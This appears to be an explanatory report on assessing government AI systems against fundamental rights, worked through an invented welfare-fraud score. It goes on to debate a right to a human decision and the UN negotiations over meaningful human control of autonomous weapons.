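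United States federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on matters such as civil rights, privacy, safety or access to government services. Agencies had until April 2026 to meet minimum practices for such systems. They must test each system, complete an impact assessment, monitor the system in use, train its operators, and give people a way to appeal. The assessment covers the system's purpose, expected benefit, costs, data quality, and possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help build the system reviews it, and an official formally accepts the remaining risk.

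The memorandum has no scoring scale, but it requires an agency to stop using a high-impact system that doesn't meet the minimum practices, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. Agencies could use the phrase "principal basis" to argue that a score which only selects cases for investigation falls outside the rules. The rules don't cover state governments, including those now buying AI to check food-stamp applications.

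### Assessing the invented score

Suppose the welfare agency in the invented example assesses its score before using it. Every recipient is entitled to €200 a week, but the 2,000 overpaid recipients get €230. Officers need six weeks to work through 5,000 flags.

The purpose, finding overpayments, is legitimate and specific enough to test. The agency then looks for ways to do this without AI. Checking 5,000 people at random would find only 100 overpayments. A letter asking all recipients to confirm their income finds 500 in a trial. The score finds 1,200, so the agency can still argue for using it, but it should send the letters first and count only the additional overpayments the score finds.

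The agency next compares errors across the affected groups. It scores all 100,000 recipients and wrongly flags 3,800 of the 98,000 who are paid correctly. About 20,000 of those 98,000 are disabled, and the score wrongly flags them at twice the rate of the others, about 1,290 of them (6.4%) against 2,510 of the remaining 78,000 (3.2%). The agency learns why only by consulting a disability organisation, which explains that hospital stays interrupt people's payments and that these interruptions resemble unreported changes of circumstance.

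To judge severity, the agency calculates the effect of stopping payments. Stopping them for all 5,000 flagged people for six weeks withholds €6 million that they are entitled to, or €200 per person per week. That includes the 1,200 people the score flagged correctly, who are still owed €200 of their €230. The stop prevents €216,000 in overpayments. The agency would eventually repay the €6 million, but repayment would not restore a tenancy that someone had lost in the meantime.

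The likelihood of a false flag depends on how often the agency runs the score, which is one reason Article 27 requires the assessment to cover frequency. A correctly paid recipient has a 3.9% chance of a false flag in one run. If the agency ran the score every month and the errors fell at random, about 38% of correctly paid recipients would get at least one false flag within a year. Real errors tend to fall on the same people, so fewer people would be wrongly flagged, but some would lose their income repeatedly.

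The agency can avoid the worst harm by paying everyone until an officer has examined the file and heard from the recipient. That costs at most the €216,000, much of which the agency could recover from later payments. The agency also needs enough staff to review the files. If each file takes an hour, 5,000 files would occupy about 24 full-time officers for six weeks, so an agency with ten officers should flag fewer people.

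Mantelero's method rates each right separately as low, medium, high or very high, using the likelihood of harm, the number of people it could reach, its severity and the difficulty of repairing it. The invented agency's ratings might look like this:

| Right (invented example) | Payments stop at a flag | Payments continue until an officer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Social security | Very high | Low |
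| Equality | High | High |
| Fair hearing | High | Medium |
| Privacy | Medium | Medium |

The agency should reject the original scheme because a milder one finds the same overpayments. It should change the milder scheme before using it, because continuing payments does not reduce the extra false flags for disabled people. It could remove the data on interrupted payments, test the score again on past cases, and then run a limited trial. It should also write down in advance when it would abandon the scheme, for example if disabled people still receive far more false flags and nobody can justify the difference.

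### The trouble with scoring rights as risks

If the agency turned its four levels into numbers from one to four and averaged them, the original scheme would score 3 and the revised one 2. The project would seem to drop from high to medium risk even though its effect on equality had not changed. Mantelero avoids this by refusing to combine the ratings into a single number.

Assessing each right separately solves only part of the problem. Risk analysis usually multiplies the severity of a harm by its likelihood, so a grave harm to a few people can look minor. If 38 of the 3,800 wrongly flagged recipients lost their homes, an assessor could truthfully rate eviction as unlikely because it affected only 1% of them. Someone who then weighed those evictions against small savings for millions of taxpayers could find a net benefit. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin described rights as trumps because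 they are supposed to override this kind of calculation.

Lawyers usually reply that a risk rating doesn't settle whether a system is lawful, and that assessors must judge proportionality separately. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes building proportionality into the assessment through "definitional balancing". Assessors decide which right or interest prevails in a given type of situation, and revise the answer if new facts create an exception. A welfare agency might adopt a rule that is easier to check than a numerical risk rating, such as never suspending a payment before hearing from the recipient unless it has specific evidence of fraud.

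Proportionality also weighs gains against harms, but it differs from simply totalling them in two ways. First, the test of necessity comes before the weighing, so no gain, however large, can excuse a harm that a milder measure would have avoided. That alone rules out the invented scheme's automatic stop. Second, courts consider the burden on the individual rather than averaging it across everyone affected. In *Moskal v Poland* (2009), the authorities had mistakenly granted a woman an early retirement pension and withdrew it ten months later, which left her without an income. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that a state may correct such mistakes, but held by four votes to three that the sudden withdrawal placed an excessive burden on her.

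Scores such as Canada's impact levels are still a reasonable way for a government with hundreds of systems to decide which to examine first, but they are poorly suited to deciding whether a violation is acceptable.

### How completed assessments have turned out

The evidence is thin, and most of it is discouraging. The Spanish consumer federation CECU (2025) reported on pilot assessments by public and private organisations and found assessments that fell below a minimum standard of quality in both process and results. They lacked measurable indicators of harm and workable plans for reducing it, and affected groups took little or no part. Participants nonetheless broadly agreed that an assessment should be a process of reflection and participation, and that a formal checklist would not be enough. Organisations in a pilot are probably keener than most, so the results could well be worse once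 assessments become a general duty.

Canadian departments may not always complete the assessment in the first place. In 2024 the researcher Joanna Redden published a register of 303 automated tools in Canadian government, when departments had published fewer than 20 Algorithmic Impact Assessments. The public could therefore read an assessment for only a small share of the tools. This gap doesn't prove that departments broke the rules, because the directive covers only administrative decisions and many of the tools may not need an assessment.

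Under the previous administration's rules, American agencies had to bring AI that affected rights or safety up to minimum standards by December 2024 or stop using it. They reported about 350 such systems and obtained extensions for more than 200 of them, which weakened the duty to stop.

Testing led Amsterdam to abandon Smart Check, a model for selecting welfare applications to investigate, in late 2023. The city had spent several years developing it and had tried to remove bias before using it. According to 2025 reporting by MIT Technology Review and the investigative group Lighthouse Reports, an early version wrongly flagged migrants too often. After developers corrected that, the city tried the model on real applications. It wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. A council representing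 welfare recipients had opposed the project from early on, so consultation might have ended it sooner and at lower cost.

Amsterdam's officials were able to stop because they had tested the model in a trial it could fail and did not yet depend on it. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), by ECNL, a European centre for non-profit law, and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, makes the related demand that an assessment must inform the decision to use a system, not merely justify it afterwards.

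### When a government should not use the system

In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI, 78/265, without a vote. It calls on states to "refrain from or cease the use of" AI systems that are impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights, especially for people in vulnerable situations. The word "cease" extends the call to systems already in use. The resolution covers only non-military AI and, like the Assembly's other resolutions on the subject, is a recommendation.

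"Impossible" is a strict test, and the invented scheme doesn't meet it because the agency can keep paying people while officers look at their files. A better example is a system that must give reasons for refusing asylum when nobody can establish what those reasons were. "Undue" covers more systems, but the Assembly left states to judge how much risk is too much.

Under paragraph 57 of UNESCO's Recommendation, public authorities should openly assess their existing and proposed AI systems, starting with whether AI is appropriate at all. If the assessment finds that a system would violate the state's human rights obligations, the state should prohibit its use. Article 27, by contrast, allows an agency to record a serious risk, notify the regulator and carry on. The weakness of UNESCO's procedure is that the authority that wants the system also decides whether it would cause a violation.

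Officials often won't know for certain whether a system will cause harm. The precautionary argument is that they should hold back anyway if the possible harm is serious or irreversible. In *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation at All?*, Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) draw on the Collingridge dilemma about when to regulate, which gives this argument some support. A new technology is easy to change, but people can't yet foresee the harm. By the time they can see it, the technology has become expensive and difficult to change.

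The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that precaution gives no guidance when every choice carries a risk, including the choice to do nothing. A welfare agency that rejects a scoring system, for example, may keep relying on slow and prejudiced caseworkers. This is a sound objection to a blanket rule, but it matters less where the agency can test the system on past cases without acting on the results, and so learn about the harm without causing it. The case for precaution is strongest where such a test is impossible, or where a mistake would deprive someone of their life, liberty or home.

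Article 5 of the EU AI Act takes some of these decisions away from agencies. Its original bans have applied since February 2025, and several concern government directly. Authorities may not rely solely on profiling or personality traits when they use AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime. They may not score people on their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to bad treatment out of proportion to the behaviour. The Act also bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. In July 2026 the EU adopted two further bans, on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent and on AI that makes child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December.

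The ban on social scoring can apply to welfare systems. In its February 2025 guidelines, the Commission gave the example of an agency that estimates the likelihood of benefit fraud from facts with no apparent connection to fraud, such as a spouse's nationality or behaviour on social media. If the invented score used only income, address and payment records, it would probably fall outside the ban. If a supplier added social media data to improve accuracy, the score would come much closer to being banned, which is a reason to repeat the assessment after an update.

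Bans are easier to enforce than duties to assess, but they are narrow. The ban on crime prediction covers only predictions based solely on profiling, so police may still use one that combines profiling with objective facts about a person's conduct. Police may also use live facial recognition in public places for three purposes: to find certain victims and missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to locate suspects in serious crimes. National law must permit it, and the police must first complete a fundamental rights impact assessment. The assessment is already compulsory for this use, although the general duty starts only in December 2027.

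### Who can refuse

In all four instruments, the organisation that wants the system writes the assessment. Its staff are well placed to do this because they know the work and would have to make any changes to the design. But they may also have promised savings or signed a contract, and the manager who asked for the system may be the one who rates its risks.

Each instrument adds a different check on the assessment. American agencies use a reviewer from their own staff. Canada sends the most serious systems to a cabinet committee, but the department's own answers determine which systems those are. Under Article 27, the market surveillance authority receives the results, but its approval isn't required. It can later order corrective measures if a system endangers fundamental rights, but people may already have lost benefits by then.

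Equality bodies, ombudsmen and human rights institutions are better placed to judge questions about rights than a regulator whose main work is product safety. Under the amended Act, these bodies can obtain documents through the market surveillance authority, which must provide them without undue delay, but they have no veto. ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, asks for affected people to take part throughout the assessment and for assessors to consider harm to groups and society as well as individuals. Its members may struggle to press for this. About a fifth of Europe's national rights bodies reported problems that included intimidation of their leaders and legal changes affecting their independence, according to The Brussels Times' *Fundamental rights bodies face rising threats as EU calls for urgent reforms* (2026).

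Under the EU's rules on live facial recognition, a court or an independent administrative authority must authorise each use beforehand, except in urgent cases, and the police can't go ahead if it refuses. For welfare systems, it would be reasonable to require one independent decision before an agency starts scoring 100,000 people, though not a judge's approval for every flag. The case for this is stronger if the agency intends to stop payments because of the scores. Data protection authorities already do something similar under the GDPR, but an agency has to consult them only if it concludes in its own assessment that a high risk remains.

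## What it means for a human to make the final determination

After a government approves an AI system, either a person or the system still has to decide each case. UNESCO states in paragraph 26 of its Recommendation that "final human determination should apply" where a decision may have effects that are irreversible or hard to reverse, or may involve life and death. It does not define the phrase.

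"Final" most naturally means that a person must decide before the decision takes effect. The decision can still be reopened, because paragraph 38 adds that people should be able to put their case to a staff member who can review and correct it. The condition about reversibility is harder to apply. A welfare agency can repay a stopped benefit but can't restore a lost tenancy, so officials have to consider how the decision affects the person, as well as whether they can reverse it in the agency's records.

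Paragraphs 35 and 36 are more permissive than paragraph 26. Under paragraph 36, people may cede control to an AI system "in limited contexts", though the choice remains theirs and a system can never replace their ultimate responsibility. Life and death decisions should stay with people "as a rule", which allows exceptions that paragraph 26 doesn't mention. One likely exception is a ship's defence system that shoots down missiles faster than the crew could react. Paragraph 35 requires that it always be possible to attribute responsibility to a person or an existing legal entity, so an agency can answer for a result even if no individual does.

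### Three things the phrase can mean

When a government says that humans remain in charge, it could mean that a person decides each case, that the public (usually through its legislature) has chosen which decisions to hand over, or that someone is always accountable for the result. A system can meet one of these conditions and fail another, as different versions of the invented agency show.

| Invented version of the agency | Does a person decide each case? | Did the public choose to delegate? | Does someone answer for the result? |
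|---|---|---|---|
| A statute orders payments to stop at a flag, and the agency must compensate for mistakes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A manager installs the score in secret, but named officers examine and decide every file | Yes | No | Yes |
| A statute approves the score and officers decide, but no record shows who decided, and the agency and its supplier blame each other | Yes | Yes | Not in practice |
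| A statute approves the score, and officers sign long lists of flags unread | No | Yes | In name only |

According to *Human Control and Discretion in AI-driven Decision-making in Government* (Mitrou, Janssen and Loukis, 2021), a German authority may fully automate a decision only if a law allows it and the authority has no discretion over the conditions or the outcome. The legislature has chosen which decisions may be automated, and a citizen can still take the authority to court, but no official considers the individual case.

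Officers who sign lists without reading them are responsible for decisions they did not make. In a 2019 report for the Council of Europe, the legal scholar Karen Yeung warned that people in this role can become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for a system they only partly control.

Of these versions, only the one in which the agency's score was secretly installed has human determination in the strict sense, because its officers both decide every case and are accountable for the result. Public approval of the system is a separate requirement, and neither can substitute for the other. Meaningful human control also requires the system's own behaviour to respond to relevant human reasons.

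In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the American law professor Aziz Huq (2020) argues that a right to a human decision would be empty unless it meant that a person uses judgment after the system has classified the individual. His reason is that human choices already run all through machine learning. Without that requirement, a supplier could say that people already decide every case, because engineers chose the data, the outcome to predict and the threshold for a flag.

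### The capacity to decide otherwise

An official has the capacity for human determination if the conditions of the job let them reach a different decision from the one the system suggests. The five conditions are authority, information, competence, time and freedom from penalty. The official is still bound by the law, so where a rule fixes the outcome, deciding differently means being able to correct the facts to which the agency applies the rule.

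Suppose the hypothetical score flags a disabled woman because a hospital stay interrupted her payments. She is entitled to everything she receives. An officer working under all five conditions asks her about the gap, reads the hospital's letter and clears the flag. If any one of these conditions is missing, she can lose her payments.

Without authority, the officer can only add a comment to the file. A supervisor then confirms the day's flags from a list that doesn't show the comments, so the only person who knows the facts can't act on them. It would be fine for the supervisor to make the determination instead if the supervisor read the file and heard from the claimant.

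An officer who sees only a name, a red marker and a number can't tell that the gap in payments caused the flag, and so doesn't know what to ask. The agency's records may not be enough either, since the hospital letter is probably at the claimant's home.

An officer who lacks competence may have the letter but not know that the benefit rules allow for hospital stays. Misreading the statistics is just as damaging. If managers have told staff that the score is 95.4% accurate, an officer could easily think that a flag has a 95.4% chance of being right, when only 24% of flags are right in this invented example.

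How long an officer can spend on each file depends on staffing. With ten officers instead of the 24 it needs, the invented agency could give each file about 25 minutes, which is enough to read it but perhaps not to reach the claimant and wait for a letter. Some governments plan for much less time. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada to cut the time for a ruling on unemployment benefits from three hours to five minutes. An AI tool would read the hearing transcript and the evidence and draft a recommendation for a human referee to review.

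The Nevada plan also shows how a process can penalize disagreement. A referee who agrees with the tool only has to sign the decision, while one who disagrees has to revise it, and the state's employment department then investigates the discrepancy. The department may only want to improve the tool, but its process still gives referees a reason to agree. In the invented agency, if officers had to spend 15 minutes justifying each flag they cleared, clearing all 3,800 false flags would take 950 hours of paperwork.

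An agency can't make up for one missing condition by improving another. For example, giving an officer a full hour per file doesn't help if the officer isn't allowed to clear the flag.

Officials who have this capacity may still accept whatever the system suggests. Henderson and Scrimgeour (2026), in *Algorithmic Government*, a paper for the New Zealand think tank Maxim Institute, recommend that officials record their own judgment before they see the AI's. This works for a tool that recommends outcomes, but it is harder to apply to a score that selects cases, because an official who opens a file already knows the system flagged it. The agency could address this by mixing in some unflagged files without marking which they are.

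### The case for a right to a human decision

People affected by a decision might also have a right to have a human make it. Institute for Ethics in AI's *Aristotle and AI* (2024), a white paper from Oxford, proposes a "qualified" right, which would bar AI from making certain decisions and allow people to opt out of others or appeal against them. The European Union already has a limited version in Article 22 of the GDPR. The moral argument for such a right has five premises:

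1. A fair decision about a person takes account of that person's own circumstances.
2. The state owes that person reasons, from someone who can discuss them.
3. To settle a person's fate without anyone having considered it is an affront to their dignity.
4. Someone must take responsibility for the particular decision as well as for the system.
5. In serious cases, only a human can do all this.

The first four are all plausible as general ideals. Most of the dispute is about whether human officials live up to them and whether a machine could do so instead.

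### Individual circumstances

Legislators can't foresee every situation, so they often give officials discretion to judge what is right in a particular case. Mitrou and colleagues point out that an authority with discretion may act unlawfully if it applies uniform criteria and ignores the specific situation. They would increase human control in complex cases where the historical data lacks relevant facts, the applicable law is unclear, or officials must balance competing rights. They also cite a public body that abandoned a pilot tool for housing benefit decisions because the legislation changed too often for the tool to estimate income in advance.

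The case of Catherine Taylor shows that a person who checks an individual case can catch an automated system's mistake. An automated background check wrongly flagged Taylor, an Arkansas woman, and she did not get federal housing assistance as a result. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq, who takes the story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, treats it as the hardest example for his own position.

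Huq replies that one rescued applicant is weak evidence that human review helps applicants as a group. Reviewers correct some errors and introduce others. People with weak cases also appeal, and wealth or education may be a better predictor of who appeals than merit. If the law makes only a fixed list of facts relevant, new facts may not matter. If the data are poor, he would rather improve them for everyone than correct mistakes one at a time.

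Huq has some evidence that human discretion can make decisions worse. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal sentencing guidelines, which work like a simple formula, no longer bound judges. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. He also cites studies in which probation officers made a risk score's predictions less accurate by overriding it.

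Whether review reduces errors depends on how accurate the system already is. Suppose officers in the invented agency clear 80% of the false flags but mistakenly clear 20% of the correct ones. Without review, the agency wrongly stops 3,800 people's payments. With review, it wrongly stops 760 and misses 240 overpayments that the score had correctly flagged, so mistakes on flagged files fall from 3,800 to 1,000. Now suppose a much better score flags 1,000 people, 950 of them correctly. The same officers would clear 40 of the 50 false flags and 190 of the correct ones, so mistakes would rise from 50 to 200.

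In general, if officers clear a share *c* of the *F* false flags and a share *w* of the *T* correct ones, review reduces the number of mistakes only when *cF* is greater than *wT*. For these officers, this happens when more than one flag in five is false. Huq's objection therefore holds for very accurate systems but not for poor ones.

Counting mistakes also treats them as equally bad. In the invented example, wrongly stopping a payment takes €200 a week from someone entitled to it, while missing an overpayment costs the agency €30 a week. Even with the better score, review would protect €8,000 a week of rightful income and let €5,700 a week of overpayments continue. Elsewhere, overruling a correct warning can be the worse mistake. Huq gives the example of bail, where it may lead to a serious violent crime.

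Huq's point about fixed rules is weaker because claimants usually dispute the agency's facts. The benefit rules already address hospital stays, but the score reflects one incorrectly. Better data might prevent the same mistake next year, but the woman in the example needs her payments now.

### Reasons

When officials give reasons, people can learn whether a decision was lawful and what they would have to show to change it. Giving reasons also shows respect, because it treats the person as someone the state must try to convince. A welfare officer who says "you didn't report a change in your circumstances" can hear the answer "I was in hospital" and change their mind.

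Huq doubts that people are much better than machines at explaining decisions. Officials can't see fully into their own minds, and a defendant without legal training may find a criminal court as baffling as an algorithm. The state also often acts without giving reasons, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal. Designers build reasons into a system when they choose what it should predict and from which data. Another program may be better than an official at explaining to someone why a model classified them as it did.

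In *The Automated State*, Engstrom (2024) adds that the law has never required anything close to full transparency from government. He warns that new procedural burdens can weaken agencies that already struggle to act, and that well-resourced parties exploit such procedures more easily than others do.

These are good replies to anyone who thinks that human decisions are transparent. But the designers' reasons justify using the score in general, while the claimant wants to know why the agency should stop her payment. A program can explain that the gap in payments caused the flag, but that doesn't justify stopping her payment. She needs someone, or something, that can assess the explanation against the law and her evidence.

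Huq was writing in 2020 about predictive models, which usually work from a fixed set of facts. A language model can now read the hospital letter, ask a follow-up question and write a fluent justification. This weakens the claim that only people can consider unexpected circumstances or give reasons. It also makes written reasons weaker evidence that a person has thought about the case. If a Nevada referee signs a well-argued draft after five minutes, we can't tell from the draft whether the referee considered its reasoning. Written reasons show that a person made the decision only if that person reached the conclusion because of them.

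### Dignity, and the machine that always agrees with the expert

In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), the philosopher Christine Susienka imagines an AI system that always reaches the conclusion a human expert would, so its decisions are no less accurate. She argues that handing it a decision such as a life sentence, or a refusal to pay for life-saving treatment, would still risk degrading human dignity.

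Susienka's argument relies on what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, the respect that people deserve simply as moral agents. She says that showing it requires somebody to "bear the moral weight" of the decision. This means endorsing the judgment for this particular person while understanding what it will do to their life. A judge has a duty to the defendant and a doctor has one to the patient. Someone who merely reports a machine's output hasn't carried out that duty, even if the output is correct. She thinks AI can't carry it out either, because it isn't self-conscious and doesn't share human vulnerability.

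Huq objects that "dignity" is too vague to support a right unless a fuller theory gives it content. A 2011 survey found that US Supreme Court justices had used the word in five different senses. Huq also doubts that human decisions are more dignified in practice. A claimant may have to expose embarrassing facts to a powerful stranger who is in a hurry or dislikes the claimant. People who already feel stigma about claiming benefits might prefer an impersonal system. Huq and The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* both raise the possibility that wanting a human to decide is a habit later generations won't share.

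In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) reject the inference that replacing flawed people with machines must be an improvement, arguing that it overlooks the emotional and moral considerations special to decisions about human beings. This is a fair criticism of treating human decisions only as a source of error, but it doesn't show that an official will take those considerations seriously.

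Susienka recognises that her argument therefore supports requiring more than a human signature. She doubts that a person who may override the machine but is under pressure to agree can protect anyone's dignity. By her standard, a rushed officer who stops a payment without thinking about the claimant has failed to show respect, whether or not a computer was involved. The claim to dignity is strongest for decisions about life, liberty or a home, where it matters most that somebody has thought about the consequences. Automatically renewing a parking permit does not seem to offend dignity in the same way.

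If people have to pay or push for human attention, access to it also becomes unequal. Levesque (2024) calls elites' escape from automated treatment "analog privilege". For example, the well-off get lawyers while others get software, and humans review the social media posts of a select few. An opt-out from automated welfare decisions could produce the same division if only confident, well-advised claimants used it.

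### When the machine is more accurate

Susienka's example gives the machine and the expert equal accuracy to isolate what else matters. If the machine is more accurate than the expert, insisting on a human decision means accepting more mistakes, some of which may be fatal.

Microsoft AI published evidence of such a gap in the journal *Science* in October 2026. Its system, MAI-DxO, coordinates several AI agents that question a simulated patient, order tests and discuss the diagnosis. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it diagnosed 83% correctly, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who had reference materials, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. On 325 emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. Most of this accuracy came from the underlying models. OpenAI's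 GPT-5 alone, with a short prompt, reached 79% on the hard cases, according to UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*.

The physicians worked alone, although specialists or teams usually handle such difficult cases. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) notes that the emergency cases were selected files with a known final diagnosis. If a file didn't answer a question, the simulation could supply an answer that nobody had observed in the patient. The study measured whether the diagnosis was correct and didn't follow patients to see whether they got better.

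Even so, it is strong evidence that a human expert is not always the more accurate judge of a difficult factual question. A health service that refused such help on principle could be failing its patients. Shany (2025), in *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill*, notes that people may claim better-than-human AI services as a matter of right, for example under the right to the highest attainable standard of health. The same reasoning could apply to an agency that makes claimants wait months for an official when software could pay them correctly today.

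The result doesn't carry over directly to other public decisions. Doctors can often confirm a diagnosis later, but no test reveals whether a claimant's illness was a good enough excuse for reporting a change late, because that is partly a question of values. Doctors and patients also usually want the same thing, whereas an agency trying to save money may not want what the claimant wants. Patients normally decide whether to accept treatment after a diagnosis, but claimants have no say in whether the agency stops a payment. A high score for one AI system also shows nothing about another, such as a hypothetical fraud-scoring system whose flags are wrong three times out of four.

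Better outcomes also don't settle all of the moral argument. In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas calls it a "massive 'if'" whether AI could yield better decisions. That is now much less doubtful for diagnosis. But he adds that even then, it would remain open whether a system could justify its decisions and answer for them, and whether those decisions could have the reciprocity of one human judging another. Judges can become defendants themselves, and they have some idea of what prison would mean for them.

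When accuracy and human judgment conflict, it matters what an error would do and whom it would harm. A patient with a dangerous disease has good reason to prefer the more accurate diagnostician, whether human or machine. A defendant facing prison may reasonably want the more accurate system's findings in evidence, but a human judge to decide what punishment is deserved.

### Responsibility

UNESCO says that responsibility for decisions based in any way on an AI system should always be attributable to "AI actors", the people and organisations involved with the system, according to their role. This ensures that somebody is held accountable for mistakes. Susienka wants somebody to take responsibility for correct decisions too. She worries that citizens and officials who hand over hard choices will stop seeing the state of their society as their concern. A judge who has to impose a harsh sentence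 in person has to consider whether the law should be so harsh. Similarly, a welfare officer who sees three hospital patients flagged in one week may ask what is wrong with the score, but nobody is prompted to ask if the system stops payments automatically.

The objection is that responsibility doesn't require a person in each case. A minister can answer for an automated scheme just as they can for a bridge that others designed. Adding an official at the end may even blur responsibility, since the agency can blame the official, who can blame the score. Huq would rely on frequent audits instead. He accepts that human involvement can have wider benefits, such as slowing a state that could otherwise use force easily, or leaving room for the law to develop. But he regards these as reasons to design institutions well, not as the basis of an individual right.

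Audits can find patterns of error, such as the extra false flags for disabled people, but they usually come too late for a person whose payments are about to stop. A minister's responsibility doesn't help that person either, unless someone below the minister has the power to keep the payments going.

### How far the right should reach

Several scholars would replace the right to a human decision with something else. Huq tentatively suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would at least rule out flawed training data and departures from the industry's usual standards. He argues that a mistaken decision from a sound system is not necessarily a wrong, because even criminal courts knowingly accept some risk of convicting innocent people. But the state still owes a benefit to a claimant who lost it unlawfully, even if its procedure was careful, so good calibration can only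 be an additional right.

*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes an individual right, modelled on due process, to challenge AI decisions. Such a right suits decisions that an authority can correct, such as a mistaken tax bill. A challenge to an eviction or a deportation is much less useful unless the person can bring it before the decision takes effect.

In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) concludes that the existing right has failed in all its purposes, from ensuring accuracy to protecting dignity. He wants legal mechanisms that strengthen human agency and don't depend only on a person in the loop. He is right that the safeguard is close to worthless if officials merely sign what the system produces. That is a reason to guarantee officials the five conditions of capacity, but it doesn't show that human determination would fail if they had them.

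Shany (2023) finds that advocates of new human rights have justified them with moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support. The analysis gives only weak support to a general right to a human decision, because a well-tested system would serve people at least as well for many routine decisions. The case is much stronger for a qualified right covering decisions that are hard to reverse and decisions where the law calls for a value judgment.

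In the invented agency, such a right would let software send letters, pay claims and clear flags. An officer with the capacity to refuse would have to decide before any payment stopped. If the law also excused claimants who reported a change late because of serious illness, the officer would have to judge whether the illness was serious enough. A claimant who lost on that point could reasonably expect that a person had made the judgment and was willing to defend it.

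## What makes human control meaningful

An official who decides every case may have no influence over the system that selects those cases. In the invented welfare agency, an officer can clear one flag, but other people chose the data, set the threshold for a flag and set payments to stop automatically. Meaningful human control concerns those wider choices. People have this control when a system's behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons and others can trace that behaviour to a person who can answer for it.

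### A phrase from the weapons debate

In 2013 Article 36, a small British campaign group, called on governments to keep "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. The group was worried about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets by themselves once someone activates them. The person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous in this sense if its operator chooses the target and fires. An autonomous weapon doesn't need AI, since a sensor and a fixed description of the target can be enough.

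The word "meaningful" was meant to exclude token control. Article 36 gave the example of an operator who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation. The United States preferred a different phrase, and its policy since 2012 has required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its officials have argued that what matters is whether a weapon carries out the commander's intention. An automatic guidance system can sometimes do that better than a person steering by hand.

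Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. They set up a formal group of experts in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. They disagree partly about whether the existing laws of war are enough. Those laws require armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions and expects autonomous weapons to reduce some of the harm of war. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries that supported a new treaty in November 2026.

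States also disagree about when people have to exercise control. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that in 2025 the expert group's chair asked delegates whether control is always needed while a weapon selects and engages its target, or whether people can sometimes exercise it indirectly, before the weapon selects anything. If control must come at the moment of selection, no weapon that selects its own targets can meet the requirement, so it amounts to a ban on such weapons. If earlier control counts, a commander who limits the weapon's area, operating time and targets may have done enough.

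### Where the UN talks stood at the end of 2026

The expert group's December 2025 draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". A more detailed draft in July 2026 listed four measures for putting judgement and control into practice and required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, urged states to keep all of this.

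A transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that delegates negotiated the paragraphs on the human role as a single package, partly in a closed evening session. The chair had already dropped a paragraph on manufacturing. Some delegations would not accept the word "shall", which implies a treaty, and the chair feared that "should" would weaken duties that states already have.

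The group adopted its final text by consensus in early September. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair told a later meeting that the text requires "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict. In the new word order, "human" applies only to "judgment". The final text also omits the earlier references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability and ethics. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text.

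Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. According to a United Nations transcript, it also understood the text to allow autonomous functions within limits that a human has authorised beforehand. Russia told the later meeting that human control matters, but that each state should decide what form it takes. Governments can therefore endorse the same words and still disagree about the chair's 2025 question.

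In October the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for negotiations on an instrument to regulate autonomous weapons. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. That majority could not force a decision at the CCW's review conference in November, because the treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus. Russia held up the agenda on the first day by objecting to observers taking part. According to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, the United States preferred non-binding guidelines and planned for governments to draft them over five years.

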